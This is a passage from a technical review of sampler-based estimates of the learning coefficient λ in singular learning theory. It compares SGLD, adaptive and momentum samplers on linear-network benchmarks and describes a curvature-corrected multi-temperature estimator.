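In one of two tests of SGLD, Furman and Lau compared it with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) on a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. MALA uses all the data at every step and rejects some proposed moves to correct for the step size. The two samplers gave nearly the same estimates for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster on the larger ones.

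SGLD estimates at randomly chosen zero-loss points of linear networks with up to 100 million parameters agreed well with Aoyagi's formula for the smallest λ on the zero-loss set. But the formula gives only a lower bound on λ at an arbitrary point, so this test does not show whether the estimates follow changes in λ from point to point.

Hitchcock and Hoogland built their benchmark to remove this limitation. All layers of a network have the same width, and the benchmark generates two kinds of zero-loss point:

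- At a *special* point, every layer has the same rank as the target and keeps the same directions, which gives the smallest λ on the zero-loss set. Aoyagi's formula supplies the value.
- At a *random* point, each layer has a randomly chosen rank and its rows and columns are shuffled. The point's rank pattern determines λ, through the theorem for equal widths discussed earlier. Hitchcock and Hoogland call these points "generic", although they need not be generic points of a component.

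A random change of basis then turns the zeros and ones in the weight matrices into ordinary-looking weights without changing λ or m. For a random point, a program has to find every maximal rank pattern above the point's own. The number of these patterns grows so quickly that Hitchcock and Hoogland could use random points only in networks with up to about 10,000 parameters. The special points came from four classes of larger networks, with roughly 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters.

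The paper compares five samplers on 100 problems per class, using a million training examples, minibatches of 500 and γ = 1. Each chain ran for 50,000 steps, and the first 90% were discarded. The main measure is the relative error (λ − λ̂)/λ, which the paper plots but does not tabulate.

In the 10-million-parameter class, every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs failed numerically at those step sizes. Two adaptive versions, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their errors varied less. They also did best at 100 million parameters, though by a smaller margin. The results at 100,000 parameters were less clear.

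RMSPropSGLD divides each weight's step size by a running average of its recent gradient size. This gives weights with large gradients a smaller step size and weights with small gradients a larger one, which probably helps with the conflict described above. AdamSGLD does the same and also averages the gradients themselves.

Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD because its failures are easy to recognise. Above a certain step size, its estimates jump to several orders of magnitude above d/2, the largest possible λ, and the loss spikes sharply. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, with no obvious sign that it is failing.

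They found a similar advantage in a four-layer attention-only transformer trained on text, where they estimated λ for single attention heads while keeping the other weights fixed. Unlike SGLD, RMSPropSGLD gave curves over training that were consistent across step sizes. The true coefficients are unknown for this model, so the experiment tests the stability of the estimates but not their accuracy.

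The comparison between special and random points in the small networks is the most relevant to this question. Each sampler used the step size that gave the best average accuracy, and choosing that step size requires knowing the true λ.

| Sampler | Difference from SGLD | Random points | Special points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | None | Accurate | Too low, more variable |
| RMSPropSGLD | Separate step size for each weight | Too high | At most slightly too high, more variable |
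| AdamSGLD | Same, with averaged gradients | Too high | At most slightly too high, more variable |
| SGHMC | Momentum with constant friction | Accurate | Accurate, more variable |
| SGNHT | Momentum with self-adjusting friction | Accurate | Accurate, more variable |

The two momentum methods, SGHMC and SGNHT, performed best overall in these small networks, but the adaptive methods did better at special points in the large ones. Nobody has tested whether the adaptive methods also overestimate λ at less degenerate points of large networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates in small networks.

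They also warn against extrapolating from linear networks, which cover only some kinds of degeneracy. For example, the benchmark contains no point like the duplicated tanh unit, where λ is less than half the codimension. It is also a weak test of the effect of multiplicity. In the 100-million-parameter class, λ is above 62,500 and m is at most 401, so the logarithm should lower an estimate by less than 0.1%.

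### Using several temperatures

Ferry and colleagues developed an estimator that does not depend on the loss at w*. For β near 1/log n, the average of nLₙ(w) is approximately nLₙ(w*) + λ/β, so plotting this average against 1/β should give a straight line with slope λ. With limited data the plot can bend, and the slope of a fitted line then depends on the temperatures used. Their curvature-corrected estimator instead fits a quadratic and estimates λ as its slope at β = 1/log n.

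For each estimate, they used MALA to sample at twelve inverse temperatures, from 0.1 to 10 times 1/log n, and fitted the curve to those within a factor of four of 1/log n. They repeated the procedure four times to measure sampling error. They added to this error half the change in the estimate when they narrowed the range to a factor of two, to measure how much the choice of temperatures matters.

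In the earlier rank-2 test on a frozen random network, the older estimators matched the count of first-order directions as well as the new one did. The test therefore supports all the estimators but does not show that the correction improves accuracy. No exact λ was available for comparison when the adapter had spare rank, or in the experiments on rotated digits and RoBERTa.

The correction does not remove the effect of a logarithm. At the centre of the cross, the slope at a single temperature is

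½ − 1/ℓ − 1/ℓ², where ℓ = log(nβ) + 1.96.

At nβ = 10⁴ this is 0.40, slightly further from ½ than the one-temperature value of 0.41. Ferry and colleagues give an example of two points that both have λ = 3 but have multiplicities of 2 and 3. This would be a natural test, but they did not estimate λ at those points.

### Ranking distant points and resolving close ones

An estimator can rank points correctly without giving accurate values, for example when every estimate is too low by the same factor. Hitchcock and Hoogland measured ranking accuracy as the proportion of pairs whose estimates are in the same order as the true coefficients. In the larger models, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD again did well over the widest range of step sizes. Their rankings became reliable at smaller step sizes than their values did.

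These rankings compare special points from different networks, because the benchmark draws a new depth, width and target rank for each problem. In the 10-million-parameter class, the true λ can range from about 66,000 to 1.9 million, but within a single network of equal widths, the largest λ is less than twice the smallest. The rankings therefore show that samplers can order networks that differ greatly in size, which is easier than ordering strata of one zero-loss set.

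The small-network comparison gives indirect evidence about strata. SGLD underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate points, and the adaptive samplers overestimated it at the less degenerate ones. Both errors widen the gap between the two kinds of point, so the estimates would tend to be in the right order but too far apart.

Comparisons of trained networks also depend on ranking. Lau and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 image classifier had a lower estimated λ when they trained it with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum. They recommend relying only on relative values in such cases, because the true coefficients are unknown. But these networks came from separate training runs and may not compute the same function.

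None of these experiments tests whether an estimator can distinguish a special point from its close neighbours. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark, the change of basis keeps the nonzero singular values of every layer between 0.37 and 2.72, so every test point is at least 0.37 away from any parameter at which one of its layers has lower rank. With γ = 1, the restraint allows a standard deviation of 1 in flat directions, so it alone does not keep the sampler away from those more degenerate parameters. Whether the sampler reaches them depends on the step size and the length of the run.

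The two-unit tanh network would allow a direct test because its exact coefficients are known. One could estimate λ at a series of zero-output points while moving the spare unit's incoming weight towards the needed unit's. By the calculation above, the estimates would decline gradually even with a perfect sampler and a well-chosen γ, whereas the true value drops suddenly from 3/2 to 5/4.
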